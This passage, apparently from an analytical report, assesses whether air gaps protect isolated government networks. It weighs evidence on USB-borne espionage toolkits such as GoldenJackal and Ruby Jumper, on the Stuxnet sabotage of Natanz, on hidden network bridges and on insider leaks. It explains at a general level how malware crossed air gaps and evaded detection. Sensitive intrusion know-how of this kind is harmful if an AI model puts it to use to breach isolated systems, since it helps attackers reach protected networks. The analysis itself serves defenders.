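At the embassy, ESET detected the group's tools in August and September 2019 and again in July 2021. The toolkit from August 2019, which ESET has never seen elsewhere, had three main parts. GoldenDealer carried programs across the gap, a second component gave the attackers remote control of a connected computer, and a third collected documents less than a week old and sent them out. The attackers wrote the destination address for the stolen files into the collector, so they must have built that version for this one victim. A few weeks later they began using other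 tools on the same computers, including another worm that spread on USB drives.

The attack on the EU government organisation ran from May 2022 to March 2024, and the group gave the infected computers different tasks. Some collected files, some stored them and passed instructions to the others, and some sent the files out through Google Drive or Outlook accounts, where the traffic would look like ordinary office use. One component copied recent documents from any USB drive that staff plugged in, along with files of any age that had a word such as "login" in their names. Another filtered stolen emails, discarding those from newsletters and press offices. ESET concluded from the long list of excluded senders that the attackers had been at work for some time.

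This second toolkit is weaker evidence about air gaps than the embassy toolkit. It could spread on USB drives and bring files back on them, but ESET says its distribution component, unlike GoldenDealer, was not built specifically for isolated systems.

ESET's account of both operations has important gaps. ESET never found out how the group first got in. At the embassy, it did not see the worm that put GoldenDealer on the drives, so it reconstructed the worm's behaviour from a later worm. Most importantly, it did not see the component that copies files from the isolated computer to the drive. ESET is sure this component exists because it saw the file collector on a connected computer taking files from a USB drive.

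That inference is reasonable but not certain, because the collector searched every drive it could reach and would also have picked up documents that staff had saved on a USB stick themselves. GoldenDealer shows that the group intended to run programs on isolated computers, and the collector shows that it took files from drives. No one has published evidence that malware copied any of the stolen files off an isolated computer.

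TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* went further than ESET, reporting that hackers had stolen sensitive information from the air-gapped systems of different European governments on at least three occasions. ESET describes one European government organisation and one South Asian embassy, and writes that the attackers "targeted" air-gapped systems. The theft may well have happened, but ESET did not observe it.

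### Ruby Jumper

In December 2025 researchers at Zscaler, an American security company, discovered a campaign that they named Ruby Jumper. They attributed it with high confidence to APT37, a group backed by North Korea. Park (2026) published the analysis, *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, on 26 February 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks*, five of the campaign's six tools were new.

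The attack begins when someone opens a malicious shortcut on an internet-connected computer. A decoy document appears, an Arabic translation of a North Korean newspaper article about the Palestinian-Israeli conflict. Meanwhile, the malware downloads more components from a commercial cloud storage service and installs a copy of the legitimate programming language Ruby, disguised as a utility for USB drives. Windows then starts Ruby every five minutes.

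Two of the tools cross the air gap. VIRUSTASK spreads the infection by hiding the files on any USB drive plugged in with at least 2 gigabytes free and replacing them with shortcuts of the same names. When the user takes the drive to another computer and clicks on what looks like their own document, the shortcut infects that computer. THUMBSBD stores commands for particular computers in a hidden folder on the drive, runs them when the drive reaches the right machine, and copies the results to the drive to be carried back. GoldenJackal's tools worked in much the same way, but in this case researchers have the component that brings the results out.

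The campaign's surveillance tools, which can record keystrokes, sound and video, communicate with their operators over the internet. They would be useful on the connected computer but could not send data back from an isolated one. One file that should carry the malicious code to a new computer is blank when the toolkit is first installed. Park thinks the attackers fill it in later, by hand or with a command.

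Zscaler did not identify any victim on an isolated computer. Park infers from the decoy document alone that the target was probably someone interested in North Korean views of the news, which doesn't point to a secret network. APT37 may use the same toolkit against many people and rely on a few of their drives reaching an isolated computer, or the campaign may have had isolated targets that Zscaler couldn't see. Ruby Jumper is good evidence that a North Korean group has built a working two-way toolkit, but it doesn't yet show that the toolkit has reached an isolated computer.

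### Other cases since 2021

Kaspersky's *Common TTPs of attacks against industrial organizations* attributes a series of attacks on industrial organisations in Eastern Europe, with medium to high confidence, to APT31, a group that Western governments link to China. In April 2022 the company found malware there that infected removable drives to take data from isolated systems. Kruglov, Kopeytsev and Snegirev (2023), in *Common TTPs of attacks against industrial organizations. Implants for gathering data*, counted at least four variants of it.

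These attackers were more selective than GoldenJackal. Their main program first recorded what was on each drive that staff used, and Kruglov and colleagues conclude that the attackers studied the contents for some time before choosing which drives to infect and how. The lure was a shortcut named after one of the victim's documents or folders. Clicking it infected the isolated computer and opened the real document, so nothing seemed wrong. The malware then tried to delete itself from the drive. A later component could take screenshots and record keystrokes, and the attackers could restrict it to a single computer by name.

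According to Kruglov and colleagues, the worm "was then used to exfiltrate data from air-gapped networks". ESET and Zscaler do not say plainly that the method worked in their cases. However, Kaspersky's public version names no victim and gives no example of a stolen file, and its full report is on a separate threat-intelligence portal. The same attackers also set up a relay inside one company's network to get data out of computers that were only segmented, which they could do without a drive.

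Many governments use secure USB drives, which keep files in an encrypted section, to move data between systems, including isolated ones. Kaspersky (2023) uncovered the TetrisPhantom campaign early that year and reported that an unknown group had exploited one type of secure drive to secretly collect sensitive data from governments in the Asia-Pacific region. The attackers put malicious code into the program on the drive that controls access to the encrypted files, so opening the drive on a new machine also loaded the malware.

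Vumetric's *New TetrisPhantom hackers steal data from secure USB drives on govt systems* (2023) reproduces Kaspersky's description of the malware copying itself through connected secure drives "to propagate to other air-gapped systems". The word "other" implies that the attackers had already infected at least one. SC Media's *Asia-Pacific govt. subjected to attacks by novel TetrisPhantom APT* reports only that one module tries to infect air-gapped systems. The theft of government data seems well established, but it is unclear how much of it came from isolated computers. The campaign also shows a weakness in the common rule of allowing only approved drives, because the drives it used were approved.

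Several other operations spread espionage malware on USB drives without any confirmed crossing of an air gap. In 2023 a USB drive carried Chinese espionage malware into a European hospital's network after an employee used it to share his presentation with a colleague at a conference in Asia. Check Point, the Israeli security company that investigated, warned that such malware could reach "potentially isolated systems", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *USB Drives Used as Trojan Horses By Camaro Dragon*, but did not report that it had. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, investigated another program that spread by USB at a Southeast Asian government organisation between June and August 2025, and did not describe it as an air-gap attack.

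SnakeDisk, a worm that IBM researchers found in August 2025, is a more doubtful case. Mühr and Chung, in *Hive0154, aka Mustang Panda, drops updated Toneshell backdoor*, suggest that the Chinese-aligned group behind it may be trying to get into isolated government systems. The worm looks up a computer's internet address and stops if the computer is outside Thailand. It carries on if the lookup fails, as it would on an isolated computer, so it could infect one. But its payload lets attackers control a computer through a live connection, which an isolated computer does not have. On this evidence, SnakeDisk does not meet ESET's definition.

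Adding GoldenJackal's two toolkits, the APT31 malware, TetrisPhantom and Ruby Jumper to ESET's 17 gives a total of at least 22. The total would be 21 without GoldenJackal's second toolkit, which the group did not build specifically for isolated systems. ESET's figure was already too low when it appeared in December 2021, because GoldenJackal had used its first toolkit at the embassy more than two years earlier. No further toolkit stands out in ESET's *APT Activity Report* (2026), which covers April to September 2026 and includes a section on new Android, Windows and Linux tools from APT37. However, the report presents only a selection of what the company saw.

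| Operation | Target | Known dates | Evidence that it crossed an air gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenJackal, first toolkit | South Asian embassy in Belarus | August 2019; group active there again in July 2021 | Purpose-built tools and files taken from drives; no one saw files leave an isolated computer |
| GoldenJackal, second toolkit | Government organisation in an EU country | May 2022 to March 2024 | Could spread on drives; no confirmed crossing |
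| APT31 malware | Industrial organisations in Eastern Europe | Found April 2022 | Kruglov and colleagues state that it took data from isolated networks, with no example |
| TetrisPhantom | Governments in the Asia-Pacific region | Several years, found early 2023 | Stolen government data; unclear how much came from isolated computers |
| Ruby Jumper | Unknown, possibly an Arabic reader | Found December 2025 | Complete two-way toolkit; no isolated victim identified |

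USBferry, one of the original 17 toolkits, has better evidence of entry than most of these. It belonged to a group called Tropic Trooper, which was after documents about defence, ships and the sea. Trend Micro, a Japanese security company, observed the group move from a military hospital to the military's physically isolated network. According to Trend Micro, the group knew that a military might use biometric locks, or check USB drives on a quarantined computer before connecting them to an isolated one, so it looked for related organisations with weaker security and started from there.

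## What does Stuxnet show about sabotage of an isolated site?

Stuxnet, one of the 17 toolkits in ESET's study, is the best-documented attempt to sabotage an isolated government site. Its likely target was the Fuel Enrichment Plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of fast-spinning cylinders called centrifuges concentrate the type of uranium that reactors and bombs need. David Sanger of the New York Times reported in 2012, citing unnamed officials, that the United States and Israel built the worm together. Neither government has officially acknowledged doing so.

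Outside researchers have analyzed the worm's code, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, counted the plant's centrifuges every few months. Nobody has published records from the plant's computers, so the connection between the code and the broken centrifuges is an inference, although a good one.

### How the worm attacked the centrifuges

Programmable logic controllers, which are small industrial computers, run the machinery in such a plant by opening valves and setting motor speeds. Engineers program these controllers from ordinary Windows computers, here using Siemens software called Step 7. Stuxnet spread between Windows computers until it reached one running Step 7, and then changed the instructions on the controllers.

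Stuxnet attacked only if the equipment matched a description in its code. According to Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, it looked for a particular Siemens processor and at least 33 frequency converters, devices that control a motor's speed, from one Finnish and one Iranian manufacturer. The three worked at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that tracks nuclear programmes.

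The better-understood version of the attack sped the centrifuges up for 15 minutes, aiming for 1,410 revolutions per second. About 27 days later, it slowed them for 50 minutes and returned them to 1,064, then waited another 27 days before starting again. Iran's IR-1 centrifuge has a nominal speed of 1,064 or 1,065 revolutions per second, and its aluminium rotor breaks at somewhere between 1,400 and 1,432. The match between these speeds and those in the attack is the main reason for thinking that the attackers were targeting Natanz.

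The rotors may never have reached the top speed in the worm's code. The worm set the Finnish converters to accelerate them by 0.3525 revolutions per second every second, or about 317 in 15 minutes. Iran often ran its centrifuges at 1,007 revolutions per second, so they would have reached about 1,324. Albright and his co-authors thought this might still be enough to destroy them, because a rotor can shake itself apart at certain speeds below its breaking point.

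Stuxnet's attack on centrifuge speed hid itself by switching off the converters' warnings and concealing the altered instructions from anyone who inspected the controller. Popular accounts say Stuxnet played recorded normal readings to the operators while the centrifuges tore themselves apart, but the recording was part of a different attack. *Matching Langner's Stuxnet analysis and Symantec's dossier update* (2011), from the Langner Group, the consultancy of the German industrial control specialist Ralph Langner, describes pre-recorded false data in a second, separate piece of controller code.

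The second piece of code closed valves so that gas pressure built up inside the centrifuges. *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), from the Institute for Science and International Security, reports that the code would have hit six of the 18 cascades (linked groups of 164 centrifuges) in one section of the plant and taken over the monitoring system so that operators saw nothing wrong. The valve attack came before the speed attack. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by Symantec's McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, dates its development to as early as November 2005 and its first appearance outside the developers' hands to November 2007. Schneier's *More on Stuxnet* (2013) quotes Langner's judgment that it was "about an order of magnitude more complex and stealthy" than the speed attack. It is not known whether the valve attack ever broke a centrifuge.

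### Planning without live commands

Stuxnet could contact a server for instructions and updates, but only from a computer with an internet connection. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* concludes that the target computers probably had none, so the attackers had to put everything needed for the sabotage into the worm itself. They had to decide beforehand which machines to attack, how fast to spin them, how long to wait and what to hide.

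The sabotage took detailed knowledge of the plant. Every controller is set up differently, so Symantec assumed that the attackers first obtained design documents, either from an insider or through earlier malware. They would then have needed a copy of the control equipment to test the code on. Some of what they knew was unavailable even to IAEA inspectors, because Iran had never declared which frequency converters it used at the plant and had not let them look at the control equipment closely enough to identify the controllers.

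The worm was useless if this information was wrong or out of date. Iran bought its equipment through smugglers and changed its supplier of frequency converters several times. If the plant had too few of the two makes of converter that Stuxnet recognised, the worm would have stayed inactive on the controller, and its makers would have had no quick way to find out why. Malware that could choose its own actions on arrival would need less of this preparation.

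### Who carried it in

Albright and colleagues thought Natanz staff might have unknowingly carried Stuxnet in on a removable drive they had used in an infected personal computer. Symantec suggested that a contractor, willing or not, or an insider may have introduced it, but labelled its whole scenario speculation.

The evidence about the step before that is firmer. Each copy of Stuxnet kept a record of the computers it had passed through. From 3,280 samples, Symantec traced about 12,000 infections back to 10 starting points in five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The attackers struck these organisations in three waves, in summer 2009, in March 2010 and in April and May 2010. In the last wave, someone plugged the same infected USB drive into three computers at one organisation. The attackers probably chose these organisations because they expected their staff or files to eventually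 reach Natanz.

The first of these infections happened about 12 hours after the attackers finished building that version of the worm. Unless a computer's clock was wrong, which Symantec says is possible, the attackers either had someone nearby or already had a way into the organisation.

Journalists have described a more direct route. In 2019 Huib Modderkolk and Kim Zetter reported in Yahoo News, citing four unnamed intelligence sources, that the Dutch intelligence service had recruited an Iranian engineer at the request of the CIA and Israel's Mossad. They wrote that he visited Natanz several times in 2007, posing as a mechanic, and collected information about the plant. He then either installed the worm himself or infected the computer of an engineer who carried it into the plant. In 2024 Modderkolk's newspaper, de Volkskrant, identified the agent as a Dutchman who had died in 2009, and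 reported that he had brought the malware in with a water pump.

The two versions disagree about the agent's nationality, and no government has confirmed either. The pump is also puzzling, since Stuxnet infected Windows computers, although an installer might have brought a laptop with it. The 2007 visits do fit the valve version of the worm, which according to McDonald and colleagues spread only through infected Step 7 project files and so needed a carrier who worked close to the control system. But that analysis had been public for six years when the first story appeared, so the fit is not independent confirmation. It is plausible that an agent was at Natanz in 2007, but there is less reason to believe the details of what he did there. If he died in January 2009, as de Volkskrant reported, he cannot have delivered the version that attacked centrifuge speeds that summer.

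### About 1,000 centrifuges

The usual estimate is that Stuxnet damaged about 1,000 centrifuges, or 11.5% of the peak of 8,692 installed in November 2009. The estimate comes from Albright and colleagues, who concluded that Iran had removed and replaced about that many in late 2009 or early 2010.

The IAEA's published totals do not show a loss on that scale. The first two rows below come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* reports (2009 and 2010), and the third from a later IAEA report reproduced in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2010).

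| Date | Centrifuges installed | In cascades being fed with uranium |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2009 | 8,692 | 3,936 |
| 29 January 2010 | 8,610 | 3,772 |
| 5 November 2010 | 8,426 | 4,816 |

Between the first two dates the total fell by only 82, to 8,610. That is exactly fifty-two and a half cascades of 164 centrifuges, which is possible only if the inspectors counted every cascade in the worst-hit section, A26, as complete. However, the same report states that Iran had disconnected "a number of" centrifuges in 11 of that section's 18 cascades. Those 11 cascades could hold 1,804 centrifuges, so 1,000 could have broken, but none of these reports gives that figure.

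Warrick (2011) reported in *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack* that cameras the inspectors had installed also recorded workers carrying out crate after crate of broken equipment over six months from late 2009.

IR-1 centrifuges often break without being attacked. Officials close to the IAEA put the normal rate at up to 10% a year, which for the whole plant would be about 870 a year, or roughly 220 in the three months between the first two counts. Losing 1,000 in three months would be more than four times the normal rate. Losing them over the six months in Warrick's account would be a little over twice the normal rate, which a bad batch of parts could more easily explain.

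Albright and colleagues considered whether a bad batch of centrifuges caused the failures in A26, the second section Iran built. They found it odd that A26 would have worse centrifuges than the first section, A24, and that these would run for so long before failing together. The Stuxnet explanation also had weaknesses, because they could not confirm that the plant used either make of frequency converter that the worm looked for, and A24 kept running almost normally. They concluded only that Stuxnet was "a reasonable explanation".

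Iranian officials confirmed part of this account. In November 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said that software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". A few days earlier Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, had said that a virus reached the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago" but that his staff had caught it before it did harm. Ahmadinejad's admission is more credible than Salehi's denial of harm, because both men had reason to play down the damage. Salehi's date fits the first wave of infections in the summer of 2009.

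### How long was Iran delayed?

The longest estimate of the delay is an internal US government one, that Stuxnet set back Iran's ability to build a weapon by at least a year and a half, according to the K1 Project's *Cyber-warfare slows down Iran's nuclear program*. The government has not published its reasoning, and officials who had backed the operation would have wanted it to look successful.

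Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, argued that Stuxnet did not set back Iran's nuclear programme at all. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013), she calls the evidence of damage circumstantial and suggests that Stuxnet may even have helped Iran. She told Infosecurity Magazine (*Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*) that the attack made Iran more careful about protecting its nuclear sites, while the rest of the world relaxed because it thought the programme had suffered a major setback.

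Uranium production figures support her. By Iran's estimate, the plant made 924 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, weighed as gas, in the 346 days to 30 October 2009, or about 81 kilograms a month. Between the IAEA's physical checks of 22 November 2009 and 17 October 2010, it made another 1,327 kilograms, or about 123 a month. Monthly production was about 50% higher in the period when Stuxnet should have reduced it most. The Cato Institute's *Cyberwar on Iran Won't Work. Here's Why* adds that the stockpile grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013. Cato generally opposes American intervention abroad, but its starting figure matches the IAEA's.

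The number of cascades in use suggests instead that Stuxnet set the plant back. In June 2009 Iran was enriching uranium in 12 cascades of A26. If all 18 in A24 were also running, as they were that August, the plant had 30 in use. The total fell to 24 by November and had recovered only to 29 a year later. Over the same period, the number of centrifuges installed, which had been rising steadily, stopped growing. By this measure the plant lost about 17 months of expansion, close to the American estimate. Some of the loss may have had other causes, since nobody knows when the worm reached the controllers.

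Both measures can be right, because Iran got more out of the centrifuges that still worked. For much of 2010 it also fed in more raw material for each kilogram of product, which suggests that the centrifuges were running inefficiently. In a February 2011 analysis quoted by Dawn, Albright, Brannan and Walrond wrote that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and helped to slow the plant's expansion, but "did not stop it or even delay the continued buildup" of low-enriched uranium. Later that year, Albright and Stricker judged in *Iran's Nuclear Program in 2011* that Iran had largely recovered.

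The most reasonable reading of this evidence is that Stuxnet delayed Iran's centrifuge expansion by a year or more but did not reduce its stockpile. Whether the delay mattered depends on what Iran would have done with the extra centrifuges, which nobody outside its government knew.

### What the air gap cost the attackers

Before it found the older version of Stuxnet, Symantec guessed that a full development cycle took about six months and five to ten core programmers, besides managers and testers. Counting from November 2005, the attackers had been working for more than three and a half years when they launched the first wave in June 2009.

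Only part of this effort was due to the air gap. The attackers would have needed to understand the centrifuges to break them unnoticed even if the network had been connected to the internet. They also stole digital certificates from two companies so that Windows would trust their software, and these would have been just as useful against a connected target.

The four zero-days in Stuxnet, software flaws that nobody had yet fixed, don't measure the air gap's strength, because only one was mainly useful for infecting computers from USB drives. Two gave the worm more control over a computer it had already reached. The third let it spread across a local network through the Windows printing service, and a magazine had published details of that flaw in April 2009. The fourth, the shortcut flaw, was the one suited to USB drives, and the attackers did not add it until March 2010. If the version from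 June 2009 broke the centrifuges, it crossed the air gap without that flaw.

Isolation probably hampered the attackers more by slowing corrections, as it does with espionage toolkits. Infected computers on a local network could pass a new version to one another, but someone had to bring it there first. Eight months passed between the first wave and the second.

The attackers probably couldn't watch the rotors live, so they may have had to learn their results from the IAEA. The agency sent its report on the disconnected cascades to the governments on its board, including the US, on 18 February 2010. Symantec dates the attackers' next version to 1 March. This may be a coincidence, and an agent inside the plant would have been a better source. But inspectors don't publish quarterly reports on most secret sites, so someone who sabotaged a training run at an isolated AI project might never find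 out whether it had worked.

### How the worm's spread gave it away

Because the attackers could not steer the worm over a network connection, it had to copy itself from machine to machine to find the right computer. Its makers tried to limit the spread. For example, a copy on a USB drive deleted itself after infecting three computers. The worm still spread widely, and by late September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 60% of them in Iran. The count left out isolated computers because it included only those that could reach the attackers' servers.

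Stuxnet's spread outside Natanz can be explained without an escape from the plant. According to Symantec's record of infections, the worm was already loose in the five organisations outside the plant, and it spread from them to the partners they worked with. In the popular account, given for example in an archived copy of Wikipedia's article on Stuxnet, a programming error let the worm escape from Natanz on an engineer's computer, which he later connected to the internet. A copy may have left Natanz as well, but no published sample shows it.

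The March 2010 version, the first to exploit the shortcut flaw, caused 69% of the infections that Symantec could trace. On 17 June, according to Zetter (2011), a report of unusual malware reached Sergey Ulasen, who worked in Belarus for VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company. The company made the discovery public. Microsoft fixed the shortcut flaw on 2 August, and four days later Symantec revealed that the worm could hide code on industrial controllers. By then the worm had been circulating for more than a year.

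The valve version, which spread only through project files, stayed hidden for much longer. It was in circulation by November 2007, but Symantec did not identify it until 2013, while its researchers were looking for earlier versions of the worm.

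## When did hidden connections or insiders defeat isolation?

Stuxnet's makers had to get their code across a real air gap. Other intruders into supposedly isolated networks had an easier task, because they could use a forgotten or tolerated connection or because they already worked there.

### Operation Highland

In June 2026 Sygnia, a company that investigates computer intrusions, published its findings on Operation Highland, its name for an intrusion by a group it calls Velvet Ant and links to China. The group had got into part of an organisation's network that had no direct internet access, and the oldest traces of its work dated from 2016. Sygnia did not name the organisation. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Autopsy*, describes it as a provider of critical infrastructure, which could be a private company or a public body. No published source identifies it as part of a government.

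Muncaster also calls the network "air-gapped", but it was only segmented, and the attackers reached the protected part through the organisation's other computers.

The attackers started with servers that faced the internet. Help Net Security's *China-linked spies backdoored authentication stack to stay hidden for years* points out that Sygnia does not explain how they got in. They installed an altered copy of a public networking tool on these servers, which gave them remote control, and disguised it as an ordinary part of the system. They then changed the settings of a web server, which The Hacker News (2026) calls a bridge, so that it passed certain requests to a second machine. Their own program on that machine opened a login session on a computer in the protected segment. To anyone watching, the traffic would have looked like a visit to a website followed by an administrator logging in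 from a neighbouring machine.

To stay inside, Velvet Ant altered the software that decides who may log in. On many Linux machines, the group replaced the component that checks passwords with its own version. Some versions accepted a secret password, while others also recorded the names and passwords of real users. Sygnia found nine versions, each built separately, and concluded that the group had plenty of resources. The attackers also altered the programs that administrators use for remote login so that they recorded the commands people typed. The attackers could turn the recording off with a hidden switch when they didn't want a record of their own work. They also added their own digital keys to some servers' lists of trusted keys, so they could get in without a password.

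Changing passwords would not have helped, because the altered login software would have recorded the new ones. Sygnia had to replace that software, and a wrong or incompatible version could have locked administrators out of machines that ran critical infrastructure. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016*, most computers in the protected segment had no internet access to download a clean copy or the other software it needed, and they ran several versions of Linux, each of which needed its own replacement. Sygnia built a laboratory to rehearse the repair, examined each machine beforehand and tested its logins immediately afterwards. The owner therefore had one of the main disadvantages of isolation, the difficulty of bringing in clean software, even though its network had not been isolated from the attackers.

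Chen Tiktin, who led Sygnia's team, recommends that companies keep offline recovery copies of critical networks and test them regularly. Isolated sites have a stronger reason than most to do this, and keeping the copies costs little compared with rebuilding from nothing.

Tiktin describes "a near-decade of undetected presence" in the internal network. The evidence for the early years is logs left by an older version of the altered software, which show that the group got in early but not that it was active throughout. Sygnia sells such investigations and benefits from spectacular cases, and outsiders cannot check its account because the victim is unnamed. But the technical findings are specific and fit what Sygnia had already reported about the group. In 2024 Sygnia found Velvet Ant using one victim's network appliances as internal command servers, and later hiding in network switches. The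 Hacker News observes that whenever defenders find one foothold, the group moves to equipment they watch less closely.

A segment its owner believes unreachable is a good example of such equipment. Sygnia warns that assuming isolation "can create a false sense of security". Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, told Muncaster that owners should ask whether any path, however indirect, would eventually let an attacker reach a system. This is good advice, but it requires owners to know every machine and login right on the network, and in 2008 the head of US Strategic Command could not find out how many computers he had.

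### The South Korean intranet

South Korea's armed forces keep a closed intranet separate from the network they use for the internet. According to Gamel (2016), the military had said this separation made the intranet safe from breaches. On 6 December 2016 the defence ministry confirmed that somebody had broken into the intranet and taken classified material, and said it assumed North Korea was responsible.

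Choi reports in *Government Loses Lawsuit Against Domestic Companies* that military prosecutors concluded the hackers first attacked the company that supplied the ministry's antivirus software, studied its source code and digital certificates, and then got into the server that relayed antivirus updates to the ministry's internet-connected computers. From there they infected those computers.

This should have confined them to the internet side. But the two networks were joined at the Defence Integrated Data Centre, where the information systems of the army, navy and air force come together. Investigators said the military had mistakenly linked the intranet to the internet during maintenance, according to a New York Times report reprinted by Proto Thema (2017). Business Insider quoted Rhee Cheol-hee, a member of parliament, as saying, "They should have removed the connector jack immediately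 after maintenance work." The ministry blamed "administrative carelessness and violation of regulation", Softpedia reported.

The malware struck on 4 August 2016 and infected 3,200 computers, including the defence minister's. About 700 of them were on the intranet, according to the Kuwaiti news agency KUNA. The military's cyber command cut the affected server off from the network in October, two months later. That month an opposition lawmaker, Kim Jin-pyo, said he thought the hackers had taken nothing sensitive from the intranet, because the server they had attacked was not directly connected to it, according to Security Affairs' *South Korea‘s military cyber command was hacked last month*. People had therefore wrongly relied on the supposed separation twice, first in judging whether a breach could happen and then in judging how bad it was.

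The size of the theft came out a year later. Rhee said that the hackers had taken 235 gigabytes of military documents, and that the ministry still did not know what was in 182 gigabytes of them. Yonhap's *North Korea stole classified data* lists what he said was in the rest:

- Operational Plan 5015, the latest South Korean and American plan for all-out war with the North, which reportedly included procedures for killing its leaders
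- Operational Plan 3100, for responding to smaller provocations
- contingency plans for special forces
- reports to senior allied commanders
- information on military facilities and power plants

The government confirmed the theft, but the ministry declined to comment on Rhee's inventory, citing security, according to The Washington Times (2017). His figures still have a good source, because they came from documents the ministry gave him at his request, as Courthouse News reported from the South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo. Rhee belonged to the party that came to power in May 2017, after the breach, so he had some reason to make the previous government look careless. It seems reasonable to accept the volume and treat the list of plans as probable.

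The case against North Korea rests on an internet address in the Chinese city of Shenyang, which North Korean hackers had used before, and on malware that resembled theirs. Gamel (2016) reported that a North Korean propaganda website replied that no competent hacker would expose his address. An address is weak evidence, because attackers can route their traffic through other people's computers. The similar malware is somewhat better evidence, and the ministry's investigators still blamed the North in May 2017.

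Nobody has publicly established who joined the two networks. The government sued the antivirus supplier and the company that had built the military network for 5 billion won (about $4 million), claiming they had failed to keep the networks separate and had not reported an earlier hack. A Seoul court rejected the claim in 2020.

A smaller incident in 2009 also happened because someone forgot to unplug something. That November, a South Korean military officer left a USB device in a computer when switching it from the intranet to the internet. Hackers took an 11-page briefing on the joint war plans, which the ministry said contained nothing critical.

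### Insiders with permission to log in

The three best-known American leaks of this century came from networks kept apart from the internet, and none of the leakers had to break in.

Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, worked on SIPRNet, the secret-level network that Agent.btz had infected about a year earlier. In January 2010 she copied roughly 480,000 field reports from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and in March and April about 250,000 State Department cables. She put them on rewritable CDs, moved them to her own laptop and sent them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. The military's ban on thumb drives was still in force when she started, but soldiers could use discs.

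Nobody noticed Manning copying the files. WikiLeaks began publishing material from her in February, but the Army arrested her only in late May, almost five months after the first copies, when a former hacker reported her for describing what she had done in an online chat with him. In March 2011 Defense Department officials told the Senate that they had disabled writing to removable media on 88% of SIPRNet computers. They left it on for the other 12% because people needed it for their work, which was also why the drone crews at Creech had been exempted.

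Edward Snowden, a contract systems administrator for the NSA in Hawaii, took files from the agency's internal top-secret network, NSANet. The House intelligence committee concluded in 2016 that his mass copying began in July 2012 and that he took 1.5 million documents. Snowden says he took far fewer. Officials quoted by the New York Times in 2014 said he used a web crawler, a program that follows links and copies what it finds. When colleagues questioned his activity, he told them it was maintenance. His office had not yet installed newer monitoring software that might have detected the copying. In his memoir, he describes carrying the files out on memory cards small enough to hide inside a Rubik's Cube.

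Snowden flew to Hong Kong in May 2013, and the Guardian published the first of the documents on 5 June, about 11 months after the committee's starting date. There is no public sign that the NSA had recognised the copying as theft before he left. In August its director, Keith Alexander, said that the agency would cut about 90% of its systems administrators and automate their work. That would leave far fewer people able to copy files as Snowden had, although each remaining administrator would presumably have wider access.

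Jack Teixeira, a young airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, needed no technical skill to leak documents from the top-secret network JWICS. His job maintaining computer systems at a base on Cape Cod gave him access to it. From early 2022, according to prosecutors, he looked up hundreds of classified documents unrelated to his work, many of them about the war in Ukraine. He typed out their contents for friends on Discord, a chat service. Later he took printed copies home and posted photographs of them.

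The Air Force inspector general found that Jack Teixeira's supervisors had seen him reading intelligence he had no need for and taking notes on it, and had told him in the autumn of 2022 to stop. They did not report this to security officials, although the rules required it, and nobody monitored what staff printed. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, a week after the New York Times reported that classified documents were circulating online and more than a year after he began leaking them.

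Manning alone took more than 700,000 documents from SIPRNet, where Agent.btz appears to have stalled because it couldn't connect to its operators. She could read and choose files and carry them out herself, so the lack of an internet connection meant only that she had to spend a few minutes copying them to disc.

Isolation did force all three leakers to carry something out of a building, which gave their employers chances to catch them that they would not have had if the leakers had emailed a journalist. A locked disc drive would have hindered Manning, and a printer log might have exposed Teixeira. The employers made little use of these chances, and each leak came to light through a tip or a publication.

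Stricter rules after Snowden did not end the problem at the NSA. In August 2016 the FBI arrested another NSA contractor, Harold Martin. Investigators at first found six classified documents. eWeek's *NSA Contractor Committed ‘Breathtaking’ Thefts, DOJ Alleges* (2016) reports that two months later prosecutors alleged he had stolen 50 terabytes of data. That is more than 200 times the volume reported missing in South Korea. It is unclear how much of the data came from isolated computers.

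Even after a leak is discovered, it can be hard to tell an insider from an intruder. In 2024, South Korea arrested an employee of its military intelligence command for allegedly passing on secrets, reportedly about the command's spies. He said someone had hacked his laptop, but the command told lawmakers that the leak was not a hack, according to ABC News' *South Korean military intel official arrested for allegedly leaking secrets*.

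### What the Indian air chief was worried about

Asked about honey traps, the use of romance to recruit spies, Ashutosh Dixit said nobody could attack India's air-gapped networks. According to NDTV's *What Shields India's Military Against Honey Traps?*, he said honey traps were only one method and mentioned loan sharks and multi-level marketing schemes as others. Money troubles and loneliness can make a person useful to a foreign service, even if that person works on an isolated network.

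Police have charged an Indian Air Force wing commander with passing war-plan documents, aircraft movements and the coordinates of sensitive sites to a suspected Pakistani agent, according to The Indian Express's *‘Not a honey trap, it’s cyber espionage’* (2026). They also accuse him of trying to install data-stealing malware on a colleague's phone. These are allegations, and the reports do not say that any of the material came from an air-gapped computer. Isolating a computer does not stop an officer from remembering where a squadron is going and typing it into his own phone.

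Dixit's claim that outsiders "cannot" attack the networks is too strong, because USB drives have carried malware into isolated networks elsewhere. The Hindustan Times noted that he did not say how India seals its networks off, so an outside observer cannot tell whether they are truly air-gapped. South Korea's military was just as confident before 2016. His other point is more persuasive, since a foreign service has more reason to approach the staff if isolation makes remote attack harder. It is hard to say how much more, because intelligence services recruited officers long before computer networks existed and would probably have taken an interest in a wing commander anyway.

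### Failure, absence and irrelevance

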